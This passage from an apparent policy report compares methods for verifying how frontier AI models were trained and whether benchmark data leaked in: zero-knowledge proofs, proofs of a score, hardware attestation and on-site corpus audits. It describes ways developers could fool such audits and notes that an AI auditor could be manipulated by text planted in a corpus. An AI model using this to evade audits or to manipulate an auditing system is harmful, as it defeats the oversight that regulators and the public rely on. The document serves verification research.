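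*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) argues that a different design could reduce the developer's overhead during training to 2–10%, even for a model with 405 billion parameters. The developer would publish Merkle roots of its data, initial weights and architecture before training, then publish hashes of intermediate results during training. An auditor's device on the network cables would separately record traffic between the machines. The auditor would pick steps at random, and the developer would have to prove that the committed data and weights produced both the hashes and the traffic.

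With ordinary commitments, a developer could publish consistent hashes for a training run that never happened. The network device addresses this weakness, but it is still a plan with 13 unsolved problems, and its creators expect a working prototype to take about three years. The plan doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the neural network for each token.

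#### Proving a score instead

Liang and colleagues' method proves how the finished model performs, not how it was trained. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves the model's loss on that text. Liang and colleagues estimate that the main operations would take 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, based on measuring those operations separately. The proof reveals nothing about the training data, but any text the auditor wrote after the commitment can't have been in those data.

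The training data must be fixed before the developer learns the audit questions; otherwise, the developer can design the data around them. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*. Their model passed a valid cryptographic audit with over 99% accuracy but scored less than 30% on new questions of the same kind. They also found that six of nine recently proposed audit systems were at least partly vulnerable. A cryptographic proof of a score on a public benchmark is therefore no evidence against contamination.

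### Hardware that vouches for its software

Some chips can run a program in a protected area that the rest of the computer can't read or alter. In a process called attestation, the chip measures the software loaded at launch and signs the result with a key that traces back to its manufacturer. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Nvidia extends the protection to GPUs and the connections between them.

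Hardware attestation identifies the software that ran but not the data it read, so the training program would also have to hash its data, and the chip would have to sign those hashes together with the final weights. A developer could still have trained the model elsewhere first, so the verifier would need to check that the initial weights were random. The verifier would also need to confirm that the deployed model has the signed final weights.

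Hardware protection can slow computation much less than cryptographic proof does. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a slowdown of under 7% for running an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and near zero for a 70-billion-parameter one. Training may slow down more because the machines exchange far more data. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes full-scale training as often impractical inside the protected area of older systems that protect only the main processor. It proposes using that area to spot-check work done on ordinary GPUs.

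| Method | Largest model in the reported results | Cost | What the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript checks (Choi and colleagues) | 1 billion parameters for the memorization test, 124 million for the simulated attacks | 1.3% of training, plus retraining | That statistical tests catch the cheating |
| Recorded updates (Liu and Sharma) | 2.02 billion | Up to 19% more time | That the developer can't alter the recording software |
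| Proof of fine-tuning (*VeriLoRA*) | 13 billion | About 1,000 times the step itself | The cryptography |
| Proof of a score (Liang and colleagues) | 13 billion | About 131 seconds, plus the commitment | The cryptography, and that the questions are new |
| Trusted hardware | 70 billion, for use only | Near zero to 7% | The chip's manufacturer and design |

### Letting an auditor search the corpus

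A developer could skip most of this and let an outside auditor search the data on its own premises. The auditor would need the same complete data, logs and checkpoints as for an open-data model, and also:

- a way to load private test questions without the developer copying them
- enough computing power to search by wording and by meaning
- the right to publish the overlap for each benchmark, even if it is embarrassing.

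The search itself is feasible. An infini-gram index of a 15-trillion-token corpus would take about 105 terabytes, which is little storage for a company that trains leading models.

The copyright inspections in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* provide some precedent for giving outsiders access to training data, and regulators can demand records. A voluntary benchmark audit would need its own agreement on what the auditor may search for and publish.

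To keep the corpus from leaking, the auditor could work on a machine with no network connection and take away only a table of overlap rates. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* recommends similarly isolated rooms for checking other evidence about AI systems. It is harder to keep the developer's sources confidential, since the auditor may learn what they are while searching the data.

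An AI system could read the training data instead and output only the result. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that such systems were one to four years away and warned that they would have to resist manipulation. A training corpus contains plenty of text written to manipulate language models, and the developer could add more. Both sides would also have to trust the AI system.

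Even an honest auditor with full access would miss most paraphrases using only the standard matching rules. A search by meaning would find more, but the auditor and developer might disagree about which matches count, so they should agree on a rule before either sees the results.

The auditor also can't search files that the developer leaves out. A Merkle root published before training would show that the developer hadn't altered the files for the audit, and retraining a few segments would help to show that the model was trained on them. The audit should also cover the post-training data, because leaked test items seen late in training have the least time to be forgotten. Those datasets are small enough to search by meaning with fairly little compute, so a developer that opened only its pretraining corpus would be withholding the data that is easiest to check.
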